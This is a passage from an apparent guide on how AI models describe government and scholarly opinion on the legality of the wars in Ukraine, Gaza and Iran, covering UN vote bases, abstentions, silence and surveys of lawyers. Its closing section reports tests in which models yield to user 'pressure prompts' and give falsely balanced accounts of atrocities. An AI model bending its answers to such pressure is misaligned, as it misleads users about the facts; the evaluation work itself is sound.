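| Counted against | Calculation | Share in favour | Wording that the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 107 of 193 | 55% | "A little over half of UN members" |
| Members that voted or abstained | 107 of 170 | 63% | "Nearly two-thirds of those recorded" |
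| Yes and no votes only | 107 of 119 | 90% | "An overwhelming majority of those that took a side" |

All three phrases are accurate, but a reader who saw only "overwhelming majority" would picture a much less divided Assembly than one who saw only "a little over half". A writer can stress Russia's isolation by choosing the last row or play it down by choosing the first.

The Assembly's rules use the base in the last row. Important questions, including recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds of members "present and voting", and the rules count abstaining members as not voting. This is the right base for explaining whether a resolution passed. All 193 members are the better base for describing how many governments have backed a position, because the abstainers and absentees are governments too. The choice of base can determine whether a resolution had majority support. Ukraine's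 resolution of February 2025 had the support of 48% of members, 53% of those recorded and 84% of those that voted for or against.

The Ukrainian news site LB.ua published the tally from the Third Committee's November 2026 vote under two headlines. One, *Більшість держав-членів ООН не підтримали проєкт резолюції щодо ситуації з правами людини* (2026), means that most UN members did not support the resolution. The other, *На засіданні Генасамблеї ООН проголосували за проєкт резолюції* (2026), means only that a vote took place, and the article reports that the resolution passed by a majority of votes although many states abstained. Both accounts are defensible, since the 77 votes in favour were 40% of UN members and 82% of yes and no votes. Ukraine's ambassador, Andrii Melnyk, said that "the majority of states" had supported the text, which is true only if one ignores the 73 abstentions.

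The 77 votes in 2026 do not show that support for Ukraine collapsed after February. Ukraine has introduced this resolution every year since 2016, and it drew only about 80 votes in December 2022, two months after 143 states rejected Russia's annexations. Many governments object on principle to human rights resolutions that single out one country. A model should compare the 2026 result with earlier votes on the same annual resolution.

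The February 2026 resolution won 90% of yes and no votes, but the governments that backed it probably represented a minority of the world's people. Euromaidan Press names the twelve states that opposed it and six that abstained, including China, India, the United States and Brazil. Bahrain's delegate said that the six Gulf states also abstained. On the UN's 2024 population projections, the opponents had about 5% of the world's people in 2026 and these twelve abstainers about 43%, so the supporters had at most 52%. Another 39 states abstained and 23 did not vote. If these 62 states together had more than about 2% of the world's people, the supporters' share was below half.

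### Which Gaza votes bear on legality

The Assembly has also voted repeatedly on Gaza since October 2023, usually by larger majorities than recent resolutions on Ukraine have received. The table separates the votes by subject because the last section's distinction between starting a war, fighting it and occupying territory also applies to votes.

| Vote | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstaining | Bearing on legality |
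|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Called for a humanitarian truce and respect for the law of war | 121 | 14 | 44 | No finding on Israel's right to use force |
| December 2023 | Demanded a humanitarian ceasefire and the release of hostages | 153 | 10 | 23 | No finding on Israel's right to use force |
| September 2024 | Demanded that Israel end its unlawful presence in occupied Palestinian territory within twelve months | 124 | 14 | 43 | The occupation |
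| December 2024 | Demanded an unconditional and permanent ceasefire | 158 | 9 | 13 | No finding on Israel's right to use force |
| June 2025 | Demanded a ceasefire and condemned starvation as a method of warfare | 149 | 12 | 19 | Wartime conduct |
| September 2025 | Endorsed a declaration on a two-state solution that condemned attacks on civilians by Hamas and by Israel | 142 | 10 | 12 | Mainly political, partly wartime conduct |
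| December 2026 | Demanded that Israel end its unlawful presence | 151 | 8 | 17 | The occupation |

None of these votes was on whether Israel could lawfully use force after the attack of 7 October 2023. A model that cites the 158 votes of December 2024 as proof that "158 countries consider Israel's war illegal" is treating a demand to stop fighting as a judgement that Israel had no right to go to war. A government can consider a war lawful and still want it to end. It can also vote for a ceasefire because civilians are dying, without having a settled view of Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence.

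The votes on the occupation do bear on legality, because the demand itself used the word "unlawful". Anews' *UN General Assembly demands Israel end unlawful presence in Palestinian territory* (2026) reports that 151 states supported the December 2026 text, as many as had supported a similar one a year earlier. Support had been lower in September 2024, but that resolution set a deadline and called on states to take steps such as restricting arms transfers, so some governments may have abstained because they did not want to take those steps. After the 2026 vote, the Palestinian envoy, Riyad Mansour, thanked the 151 states and referred in the same speech to genocide in Gaza. The text concerned the occupation, so a model should not attribute his charge of genocide to those states.

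Votes on failed amendments can show opinions that don't appear in the final votes. In October 2023 Canada proposed adding a condemnation of Hamas's attack and hostage-taking to a General Assembly resolution. The amendment received 88 votes to 55, with 23 abstentions, and failed because it needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes. "The General Assembly refused to condemn Hamas" and "most states that took a side voted to condemn Hamas" are both true of that day. A careful answer would give the count and explain the threshold.

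### Resolution 2817

Governments have not voted at the UN on whether the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026 were lawful. A model could easily mistake a well-known vote from the same war for a vote on that question.

On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The Council condemned Iran's attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, determined that they breached international law, and demanded that they stop. It also affirmed "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defense" in response to them. The two-page text does not mention the United States, Israel or their strikes. The UN's summary of the meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), does mention that the war began with those strikes.

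A model that found the vote count and the phrase about self-defence might write (this answer is invented): "The Security Council backed the campaign against Iran by 13 votes to none, affirming the right of self-defence, and 135 countries co-sponsored the resolution." The numbers are right, but the Council affirmed a right of self-defence against Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Iran launched those attacks in retaliation for the American and Israeli strikes, so the right to defend against them cannot justify those strikes.

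Opponents of the war have made the same mistake. The World Socialist Web Site claimed in *United Nations condemns Iran's self-defence strikes amid American imperialism's war of extermination* (2026) that the Council had "effectively endorsed" the war. Iran's ambassador instead complained of a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026).

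The Council members' actions that day are strong evidence against reading the vote as approval. Somalia and Pakistan, which had just voted to condemn Iran's attacks, also voted for a Russian draft that urged all parties to stop fighting and named none of them. Dawn's *Pakistan backs Bahrain, Russia draft resolutions at UNSC, urges de-escalation* describes Pakistan's explanation of its two votes. China said it shared the Gulf states' concerns but that the adopted resolution did not reflect the cause of the conflict, as Mishra reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. The Russian Mission to the UN later said it had abstained out of understanding for the Gulf states, and called the American and Israeli actions "unlawful and reckless".

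The Russian draft failed, with four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions, but the eleven governments that did not support it did not necessarily want the bombing of Iran to continue. Latvia's ambassador said that she agreed with the values in the text but could not accept it from Russia, which was violating them in Ukraine. Britain's Kariuki objected in *The draft Russian resolution does nothing to address the concerns* that the draft did nothing for the countries Iran had attacked. The draft needed nine votes to pass and would have failed however the United States voted, yet Dawn reported that the United States had vetoed it.

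Safia Southey, a lawyer, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) that the Council in effect rejected Iran's claim of self-defence without examining the strikes Iran said it was answering, although the claim depends on them. Southey thinks the resolution is nonetheless binding, partly because the Council "demands" that Iran stop. She points out that the United States called a 2024 resolution on a ceasefire in Gaza non-binding, although it used the same verb.

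She is persuasive about the gap in the Council's reasoning but overstates how much it undermines the finding. Bahrain said it was not a party to any conflict, and Kuwait said it had not allowed anyone to launch attacks from its territory, airspace or waters. If that is true, an American attack on Iran would not by itself entitle Iran to strike either country. Deliberately targeting civilians is also unlawful, whoever started the war. Iran replied that it had aimed at American bases. A model can attribute the finding against Iran to the Council, include Iran's reply, and make clear that the Council made no finding about the strikes of 28 February.

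Later meetings did not settle who had been entitled to use force. In April, China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. According to Anews' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* (2026), Russia's envoy told the General Assembly that the draft would have been a "carte blanche" for further aggression. But both states had let Resolution 2817 pass in March, which suggests that they did not regard it as a licence for the war. After the United States and Iran exchanged fire again in late June, the Council held an emergency meeting. Iran's representative accused the United States of two wars of aggression, Russia's representative defended Iran's right to self-defence, and Bahrain demanded that Iran comply with Resolution 2817. The UN (2026) reports these speeches, but no vote on who had been entitled to use force.

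### Abstention, absence and silence

An abstention is a recorded choice, but governments abstain for opposite reasons. When the General Assembly called for a truce in Gaza in October 2023, Britain and Germany abstained because the text did not condemn Hamas, while Tunisia abstained because it did not condemn Israel strongly enough. Counting all 44 abstentions for either side would group some governments with the side they had criticised. Published explanations of vote are the best guide to why a government abstained. Where a government gave none, a model should report the abstention without inferring a reason.

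Absence from a vote is weaker evidence of a state's views. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes at least two years' dues normally loses its vote in the Assembly. Venezuela had no vote in March 2022 for this reason, so it does not appear in the tally on Ukraine, although its president had publicly declared his support for Vladimir Putin. Other governments miss votes because their missions are small or because they prefer not to anger anyone. In February 2026 Venezuela's delegate criticised the Ukraine resolution on behalf of a group of states, yet Venezuela is not among the twelve recorded against it. A model that relied only on the tally would miss the position Venezuela's government had stated publicly.

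People may also misread joint statements by counting every government that did not sign as an opponent. In September 2026 France's foreign minister announced that 51 countries had backed a statement on Ukraine, 11 more than the year before. *51 из 193 государств* (Кондратьева, 2026), an article on the Russian state news site Vesti, reported that "only" 51 of the UN's 193 members had supported it. The figure is correct, but a joint statement, unlike a vote, does not give every member a chance to say no. A government may leave one unsigned because it objects to a phrase or because nobody asked it to sign.

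A practice becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and accept it as law. Governments rarely announce that acceptance, so lawyers sometimes infer it from silence.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a state's failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in a 1962 border case. Siam, now Thailand, received a map in 1908 that placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Although the map concerned Siam's own territory, its officials did not object for decades, and the Court held that Thailand had accepted it.

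Silence about the strikes on Iran meets these conditions poorly. Almost every government knew about the strikes within hours, so most were in a position to react. Whether the circumstances called for a reaction is more debatable for a small state far from the region than for a neighbour or a member of the Security Council. Time is the clearest obstacle, since by December 2026 the silence had lasted about nine months, compared with decades in the Preah Vihear case. It is also unclear what a silent government would have accepted, because American officials offered several justifications, and a government cannot endorse a rule by keeping quiet when it does not know which rule the attacker is claiming.

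Even an explicit pattern of tolerance might not be enough to change the law. The ban on force is in a treaty as well as in custom, and most international lawyers regard at least its core, the ban on aggression, as a rule that states cannot set aside by ordinary agreement. An account can report that most governments said nothing about the strikes, but their silence falls far short of supporting the legal claim that they accepted the strikes as lawful.

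### How researchers code reactions

When no vote addresses the question, researchers collect governments' statements and sort them into categories. *Mapping States' Reactions to the Syria Strikes of April 2018*, by Gurmendi Dunkelberg, Ingber and colleagues, does this for the American, British and French strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites. It separates explicit views on legality from political support. Britain published a legal argument based on humanitarian intervention, the claim that a state may use force to prevent extreme suffering, but many of the governments that backed the strikes politically did not adopt it. In the Security Council, a Russian draft resolution condemning the strikes won three votes, with eight against and four abstentions. A researcher who counted the eight votes against as endorsements of humanitarian intervention would have attributed to those governments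 an argument that most of them had not made.

The same categories help sort reactions to the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. France's foreign minister treated the operation as unlawful, saying that it contravened the principle of not using force. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, declined to judge its legality and called the legal assessment complex. Argentina's president celebrated the operation but gave no legal argument for it. Marie Miller compared the reactions of American allies and adversaries in a February 2026 article for Just Security.

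The statements that Just Security collected on the strikes on Iran, together with Russia's own account of its position, fall into at least five categories.

| Declared position | Examples |
|---|---|
| The strikes were unlawful | Spain, Italy, Russia |
| The operation did not comply with legal norms but was justified | Belgium's foreign minister |
| Support for the United States in acting, without a legal argument | Canada, Australia |
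| Support for the aims, without a judgement on legality | Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |
| No participation and no condemnation | Britain, in its joint statement of 28 February |

The table has no row for "the strikes were lawful" because none of these governments made that claim in the statements quoted. The United States and Israel did claim self-defence, but a model that counted Canada and Australia as agreeing with them on the law would add a legal opinion to two political statements. China condemned the operation, but a researcher would have to check whether it gave a legal reason before putting it in the first row. The African Union condemned both the strikes and Iran's response, but a coder should not count this organisation's statement as 55 national ones.

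Some governments do not fit into one category. France joined Britain and Germany in the statement of 28 February, which contained no condemnation, but later criticised the operation's legality, so its category depends on the date. Belgium's foreign minister acknowledged a breach of the norms, while its defence minister called the operation "absolutely justified" and left the legal question to lawyers. Before reading the statements, a coder needs to choose a rule for such cases, such as preferring the head of government or foreign minister on foreign policy. It also helps to have two people code each statement separately and to publish their disagreements.

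The choice of denominator matters here too. Suppose 40 governments called a strike unlawful, five called it lawful, 60 commented without taking a legal position and 88 said nothing (the figures are invented). It would be accurate to say either that nearly nine in ten governments that took a legal position called the strike unlawful, or that about four in five of all governments did not. A model should give the number that took a legal position along with the split among them, because 40 to 5 means something different when another 148 governments took no legal position.

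### Alliances and pressure

A sceptic could object that votes, statements and silence don't reveal what governments think, because alliances, fear and favours influence them so much. Kuziemko and Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a country rose by 59% on average when it held a temporary seat on the Council, which they read as evidence of vote buying. Southey makes a similar point about the 135 co-sponsors of Resolution 2817, whose motives may have included conviction, alliance, economic dependence on the Gulf and fear of Iranian missiles.

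The American record on Ukraine illustrates the objection. The United States co-sponsored the resolution of March 2022, voted against Ukraine's resolution in February 2025, supported one on the return of Ukrainian children that December, and abstained in February 2026. The texts differed, but the facts of the invasion had not changed, while the administration in Washington and its policy towards Moscow had. Ukraine's foreign ministry also spent five days lobbying for votes before the February 2026 meeting, and its spokesman said that it had been aiming for 90 and was pleasantly surprised by 107. Other governments have been inconsistent too. Just Security notes that some of those that condemned the strikes on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion when it happened.

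Those who defend describing state opinion can accept that governments may be insincere, because they claim only to report declared positions. Whatever Canada's prime minister privately believed about the strikes on Iran, he announced that Canada supported the United States in acting. Declared positions also matter because other governments can hold a state to what it said. The International Court of Justice has treated states' support for some General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what they accept as law, including in its 1986 judgment on American support for armed rebels in Nicaragua. Officials seldom publish their real reasons, so requiring proof of sincerity would rule out almost any description of state opinion.

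The defence works only if the model reports what states declared and makes no claim about what they believed. It can write "Canada declared its support for the United States" but not "Canada believed the strikes were lawful". Readers can easily overlook the word "declared", though, and many will take a count of governments as a count of honest legal opinions. When there is good evidence that a government was pressured or changed its policy, the model should mention it, whichever side that government is on. For the United States on Ukraine, the model would list the votes of 2022, 2025 and 2026 with their dates and the different texts, and note that the country's stated reasons for the later votes concerned peace negotiations.

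## What can be known about scholarly agreement

International lawyers have no body in which they vote, as governments do in the General Assembly. They write articles, sign letters and give interviews, and someone then sums this up as "most international lawyers agree". This is a claim about a proportion, so to check it a reader needs to know how large the group is, how many of its members answered the question, and whether those who answered resemble those who didn't.

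The best evidence of scholarly agreement would be a survey with a known sample. The next best are, roughly in order, a vote of a learned society's members, a count of published analyses, an open letter and one author's impression of the field. The ranking depends mainly on whether the method lets people who disagree say so. Surveys and votes do, and a count of analyses can. An open letter records only those who agree, and an impression depends on what its author has read.

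### The missing survey

There appears to be no representative survey of international lawyers on the use of force. *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, the introduction to a book by a British foreign ministry official, describes the nearest thing to one. The official emailed 79 lawyers in Britain who knew this area of law, and 31 took part. Thirty gave interviews, and 23 completed at least some of a questionnaire. The participants were 16 academics, eight practitioners of international law and seven former government lawyers.

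The official chose people for their influence or to cover a range of opinion, and did not claim that the results were statistically accurate. This method is a sensible way to learn how lawyers reason about hard cases, but it can't show what share of them hold a given view. The fieldwork also ended in 2018, before the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran that users now ask about.

A better survey would need a random sample of only about 150 lawyers to distinguish 85% agreement from 60%. Drawing that sample would be difficult because nobody keeps a register of the world's international lawyers. Until someone conducts such a survey, any percentage given for international lawyers as a whole is a guess, and one that appears in a model's answer is probably made up.

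Researchers at the University of Maryland and George Washington University regularly poll scholars of the Middle East for the Middle East Scholar Barometer. In 2024 they asked respondents how they would describe Israel's military actions in Gaza. The choices ranged from justified self-defence to genocide, and one was "major war crimes akin to genocide". That option and "genocide" together drew a majority, but a writer who reports a majority for "genocide" is counting people who chose the other answer. Most respondents also study politics or history, not law.

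An anonymous poll may capture the views of scholars who would not put their names to a statement. In late 2023, most of the Barometer's respondents in the United States said they censored themselves when they spoke professionally about Israel and the Palestinians.

### The genocide scholars' vote on Gaza

In August 2025 the International Association of Genocide Scholars adopted the *IAGS Resolution on Gaza* (2025), which concluded that Israel was committing genocide. The association's president, Melanie O'Brien, called it "a definitive statement from experts in the field of genocide studies" (Mirror-Spectator, 2025). The Guardian attributed the finding in its headline to the "world's top genocide scholars".

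The association announced that 86% of those voting had supported the resolution, but at first gave no other details of the vote. The Associated Press (2025) later clarified that only 28% of some 500 members had taken part. The Media Line's *Only 28% of Scholars Association's Members Voted on Gaza Genocide Resolution* reports 108 votes in favour, 18 against and three abstentions. The 86% figure excludes the abstentions. The 108 supporters were 84% of the 129 members who took part, and about 22% of a membership of 500.

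Neither 84% nor 22% is an estimate of what the members think. Support was as low as 22% only if everyone who didn't vote opposed the resolution. Emily Sample, the association's communications officer, made the opposite assumption when she told a reporter that the turnout "represents a much larger percentage of the organization that did support this". Sara Brown, a member who opposed the resolution, thought many had stayed away because they did not feel qualified to judge. None of these views is based on evidence about the other members, who number about 370. If at least 38% of them agreed with the resolution, a majority of the association did too. That is quite likely given how lopsided the vote was, but it is a guess because those members chose not to vote.

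Brown also objected to the procedure. *Genocide scholar says group pushed through Israel condemnation without debate* (Tress, 2025) reports that the leadership promised members an online discussion and then cancelled it, refused to circulate dissenting opinions on the members' email list, and would not name the drafters. Sample replied that the bylaws do not require a discussion, that a turnout below 30% was "pretty standard", and that members could argue in articles instead. The vote was valid under the association's rules, which require a 20% quorum and two-thirds support, but those rules let a fairly small group speak for the whole association.

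Anyone can join the association for $30 a year, without academic credentials. Sample confirmed that its members include policymakers and people from civil society, though she denied that it was admitting large numbers of anti-Israel activists. Brown, who is also a regional director of the American Jewish Committee, told Tress that the association used to be mostly scholars but that artists and activists had joined. Historians and sociologists of genocide have relevant knowledge, but some of them use wider definitions than the Genocide Convention's, so even a unanimous vote would not show what international lawyers think.

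Other scholars have argued the question individually, and their answers often depend on whether they see genocidal intent. Shannon Fyfe, an American legal scholar, told NPR that such intent might be the only reasonable inference from the siege of Gaza. Eran Shamir-Borer, a former head of the Israeli military's international law division, replied that the evidence did not come close to meeting the legal standard. Some scholars have changed their minds, so a description of scholarly opinion on Gaza needs a date, just as a description of a UN vote does. The historian Omer Bartov concluded in May 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, after earlier doubting it. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, changed his view after Israel ended a ceasefire and cut off aid in March 2025.

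### Presidents, letters and articles on Iran

Several legal bodies condemned the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, but no public tally shows how their members divided.

The American Society of International Law's *Presidential Statement Regarding the Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) appeared two days after the war began. In it, the society's president wrote that the Trump administration had violated the UN Charter. The society's thousands of members did not vote on the text.

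The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Statement of the President Regarding the United States Attack on Iran* (2026) is easier to misreport. Michael Scharf, the branch's president, condemned the American attack as unlawful after consulting his board. His opening paragraph also mentions a 30 to 0 board vote, but the board held that vote in January, on the American intervention in Venezuela. A careless AI summary could easily present it as a vote on Iran.

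The strongest of these statements is probably the Institute of International Law's *Declaration on the Military Operation against Iran* (2026). The Institute, founded in 1873, elects its own members from many countries. Its declaration refers to "the illegality of this operation" but gives no vote count, so it shows the position of an eminent body but not how united its members were. The declaration rests on a rule the Institute adopted in 2007, long before this war, rejecting "preventive" self-defence where no armed attack has happened or is manifestly imminent. The Institute also denounced Russia's aggression against Ukraine within a week of the 2022 invasion (Institute of International Law, 2022), which makes it harder to argue that its members object only when the United States or Israel uses force.

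In an open letter published on 2 April, more than 100 experts based in the United States called the strikes a clear violation of the Charter (Just Security, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*, 2026). Most of the signatories are law professors, and the list includes several well-known specialists and former military lawyers, as well as a sociologist, a political scientist and the president of a refugee charity. Even without those three, the letter shows that many qualified people hold this view, but it can't show what proportion do, because lawyers who thought the strikes lawful or were undecided had nothing to sign.

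Some letters have much weaker lists of signatories. The historian Norman Goda told The Media Line that he looked up people on a letter about Gaza with 800 or 900 "self-proclaimed experts in genocide studies" and found about 40 graduate students, a veterinarian and a specialist in Indian forestry. Goda rejects the genocide charge, but anyone can repeat his check. A model should take its description of signatories from the list rather than the headline.

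These texts also overlap. The April letter cites as authorities the presidents of the two American bodies and Oona Hathaway, president-elect of the American Society of International Law, who also signed it. Someone who counted the two presidential statements, the letter and Hathaway's opinion as four independent findings would be counting some of the same people twice. Scholars had also petitioned against the strikes of June 2025 on Völkerrechtsblog, a German law blog, but that petition addressed a different question, so its signatures can't be added to the count.

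A count of published analyses could avoid some of these problems. A researcher would choose a period and a list of journals and blogs, then record each author's conclusion once. Counting articles instead of authors gives too much weight to people who write a lot. For example, the British official's book examines 15 scholarly writings on Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, but they come from only eight leading scholars and their co-authors. Even a careful count would still be biased, because lawyers who think a war is plainly lawful have less to write about, and those who advise governments may not be free to publish. Nobody seems to have published such a count for the strikes on Iran.

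### A consensus that both sides report

The claim that lawyers agreed about Iran rests largely on impressions. Within days of the first strikes, Shany and Cohen wrote in Just Security that "a broad consensus appears to be building" that the strikes were unlawful, and linked to three examples. Their critics, replying in Just Security, began from "a consensus of international law experts with whom we agree", but neither article gives a count.

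An author's impression of how far scholars agree usually deserves little weight, since people tend to read and meet others who think as they do. The critics' impression has this problem, because it supports their own view. Shany and Cohen's deserves more weight because they had defended Israel's strikes of June 2025 and took Israel's fear of Iran seriously, which gave them good reason to notice colleagues who thought the new operation lawful.

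Michael Schmitt, an American authority on the law of war, had been open to the idea that the June 2025 strikes were lawful anticipatory self-defence. Shortly before the 2026 operation, he and two colleagues concluded that no similar justification remained. Agreement from people who accept a wider right of self-defence is more informative than ten more signatures from people who have always read Article 51 narrowly.

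Birchard (2026) formed a different impression that same week, writing in *Iran war*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, that "even legal experts are split". She quoted two: Marc Weller of Cambridge, who found "no available legal justification" for the attack, and Rosa Freedman of the University of Reading, who called the strikes "completely lawful". Their disagreement proves that the profession is not unanimous, but a reader who sees one scholar on each side will probably underestimate the agreement, as the participants in Koehler's experiments did. Nothing else in the article corrects that impression.

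On this evidence, it is reasonable to believe that most international lawyers who have considered the strikes think they were unlawful. That would be false only if many who disagree have stayed silent. Some may have, particularly in defence ministries, but there is no sign that there are enough of them to bring opinion close to an even split.

### The dissenting case

A minority view can still be correct, and a model that reports the consensus should be able to explain the minority's reasoning. Freedman accepts that the legal texts, read alone, leave room for debate, but she argues from the purpose of the law. She says that the UN exists to keep the peace, and that Iran had threatened its region for decades and had made clear that it wanted nuclear weapons and meant to use them. She thinks strikes to stop such a state serve the purpose of the Charter.

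The more technical argument is that the war had already started. In outline, it runs like this:

1. Iran had attacked Israel, both through the armed groups it supported and with two large missile attacks of its own in 2024.
2. That attack had only paused. After the fighting stopped in June 2025, Iran signalled that it might resume, kept supporting its allies and, according to Israel's prime minister, rebuilt its missile and nuclear programmes at sites that would soon be out of reach.
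3. A state that is defending itself against a continuing attack does not have to wait for each new blow to become imminent.
4. Israel could therefore strike in February 2026, and the United States could help at Israel's request.

Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which appears to be an American government text, makes the American version of this case. It describes the operation as "only the latest round" of an existing conflict and invokes the defence of Israel and the United States' own right of self-defence. Shany and Cohen thought Israel's strongest available argument was one that combined a continuing attack with a last chance to act, but they did not think it succeeded.

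The second step is the weak one, because ceasefires covered Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah by late 2025. If a state may treat any pause in hostilities as a continuing attack, a ceasefire gives the other side very little protection. The existence of an armed conflict also does not by itself make escalation lawful, since it only determines which wartime rules apply.

The American case has further problems. Scharf wrote that even the Pentagon recognised there was no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack, and Shany and Cohen noted that the White House's 2 March report to Congress did not mention one. If Israel had no right of self-defence, the United States could not acquire one by answering Israel's request. Weller adds that neither a hostile posture nor past provocations permit a state to use force.

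The dissenters' best reply is that the agreement reflects how academic lawyers read the Charter. *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty* describes a range from "restrictivists", who stay close to the Charter's words and distrust powerful states' claims, to "expansionists", who give more weight to its purposes and to how war has changed. Lawyers in each group tend to share political and ethical assumptions as well as legal methods. If restrictivists dominate universities, the consensus they produce against most uses of force will partly reflect who gets hired.

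This warning is fair, and it would be a serious objection if only restrictivists had condemned the strikes. But Schmitt, Shany and Cohen had all been willing to consider a wider right of self-defence. Lawyers still disagree about that right in other cases, including whether a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group. O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019) call this one of the major debates of contemporary international law, although they find the usual picture of two opposed camps too simple. A model should not present the agreement about Iran as extending to that debate, which matters for Israel's claim of self-defence after the Hamas attack.

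### When lawyers agree and governments don't

The Institute and most governments condemned the invasion of Ukraine within a week. A model trained on cases like this may treat "experts" and "the international community" as interchangeable. But lawyers broadly called the strikes on Iran unlawful, while many Western governments supported them or declined to judge.

A model that generalizes from governments' reactions may write that "opinion on the legality of the strikes is divided". This creates false balance about lawyers' views, and it also misdescribes the governments, since most of those that supported the strikes offered no legal argument. A model that generalizes from lawyers' views may write that "the strikes were widely condemned as illegal", which suggests to users that allied governments condemned them too. A model can avoid both errors by describing each group in its own sentence: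 "Most international lawyers who have written about the strikes consider them unlawful. Governments reacted in very different ways, and many took no legal position."

Lawyers were answering a legal question, while governments were deciding what to say about an ally, so the gap does not mean that either group misunderstood the law. Germany's chancellor, for instance, said that classifying the events under international law would have little effect, which is not an argument that the strikes were lawful.

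### Whose scholarship, and how much it counts

Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's Statute lists what the Court applies: treaties, custom and general principles of law. As a "subsidiary means for the determination of rules of law", it adds judicial decisions and "the teachings of the most highly qualified publicists of the various nations". ("Publicist" is an old word for a writer on public law.)

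"Subsidiary" means that scholars help show what the law is but do not make it. If every law professor agreed that a state must wait for the first missile to land, their agreement would be strong evidence of the rule only to the extent that they had read the treaties and state practice correctly. States could still change the rule. The Court seldom cites scholars in its judgments, though individual judges cite them more freely in their separate opinions.

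The words "of the various nations" set a standard that the evidence on Iran does not meet. Two of the statements came from American associations, only experts based in the United States could sign the letter, and Shany and Cohen's exchange with their critics appeared in an American journal. The Institute is the main exception. In *Is International Law International?* (2017), the legal scholar Anthea Roberts argued that international lawyers form a "divisible college", whose members study different materials and often reach different conclusions depending on where they trained. One of her examples was Russia's annexation of Crimea, on which Russian and Western scholars mostly disagreed.

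On Iran, this bias could make agreement look either stronger or weaker than it is. Adding scholars from Asia, Africa and Latin America might well strengthen the agreement, since governments outside the West were generally more critical of the strikes. Adding more American military lawyers might weaken it. On Ukraine, a wider sample would include more defenders of Russia, but Russians who publicly call the invasion unlawful can face prosecution, so their published views are a poor guide to what they think. A model can't correct for all of this, but it can report where the scholars it cites work and search in more than one language before it writes "lawyers worldwide".

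The definition of "expert" also leaves room for choice. If it covers only academics who publish on the use of force, the group will be knowledgeable but small, and will exclude serving government lawyers. If it covers everyone with an interest in human rights or security, the group will be larger but less expert. Whoever chooses the definition should do so before looking at people's conclusions. The British official found most participants through university staff pages, journal editorial boards and directories of barristers and solicitors, none of which depended on what the lawyers thought of a particular war.

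### Wording that the evidence supports

For each kind of evidence, the table gives a defensible sentence that a model could write and one that overstates the evidence. Statements by a society's officers have their own row because writers often mistake them for votes. The survey and the count of authors are invented because neither exists for Iran.

| Evidence | Supported wording | Wording that claims too much |
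|---|---|---|
| Representative survey | "In a random sample of 400 international lawyers, 82% considered the strikes unlawful." | "Lawyers are unanimous." |
| Vote of a society's members | "Of the 129 members who took part, 108 supported the resolution. The association has about 500 members." | "86% of genocide scholars say Israel is committing genocide." |
| Count of published analyses | "Of 60 authors who published legal analyses in these ten journals in March, 52 considered the strikes unlawful." | "87% of international lawyers consider the strikes unlawful." |
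| Statement by a society's officers | "The president of the American Society of International Law wrote that the strikes violated the Charter." | "American international lawyers voted to condemn the strikes." |
| Open letter | "More than 100 experts based in the United States signed a letter calling the strikes unlawful." | "Most experts signed a letter calling the strikes unlawful." |
| One author's impression | "Two Israeli law professors reported a broad consensus that the strikes were unlawful." | "Studies show a consensus that the strikes were unlawful." |

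Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a stronger claim if they come from different people, especially if some of those people would have preferred another answer. For Iran, a model could write: "Most international lawyers who have commented publicly appear to think the February 2026 strikes were unlawful, including some who accept a broad right of self-defence. A few scholars defend the strikes, and nobody has surveyed the profession." If the user wants only one sentence, the model can give just the first, as long as it keeps the words "who have commented publicly" and "appear".

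## What tests of models have found

Several tests have found models describing lopsided questions as open ones. There is much less evidence of models overstating agreement about a war, partly because hardly anyone has looked for it. Kryshtal and Samokhodskyi, the two critics of false balance discussed earlier, each built a test for false balance.

### Users who ask for balance

In April 2026, Kryshtal tested nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A configuration is a model in a particular mode, so Claude Sonnet 4 counts twice, once answering directly and once reasoning at length first. Each configuration had 90 three-turn conversations with a simulated user, such as an aid worker preparing a report.

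Claude Opus 4 wrote 15 basic scenarios, set in places such as Ukraine, Myanmar, South Sudan and Belfast, and a peacebuilding practitioner checked that they were realistic. Each had five variations. Three changed the user's profession, the region or the period, one added slurs or coded language, and one used a **pressure prompt**, a user message that pushes the model towards a particular framing. An example is "I need a neutral, balanced analysis" in a conversation about a genocide. Claude Sonnet 4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for insensitivity to the conflict, and Kryshtal counted 7 or more as a failure.

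Failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4. Five configurations failed at least 80% of the time under pressure prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking was the only configuration that did no worse under these prompts than in the basic scenarios. The table compares four configurations. Its last column is based on the assumption that 15 of the 90 conversations used pressure prompts, which fits the published percentages.

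| Configuration | All conversations | Basic scenarios | Pressure prompts | All except pressure prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended thinking | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 20% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 13% | 100% | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 20% | 87% | 39% |

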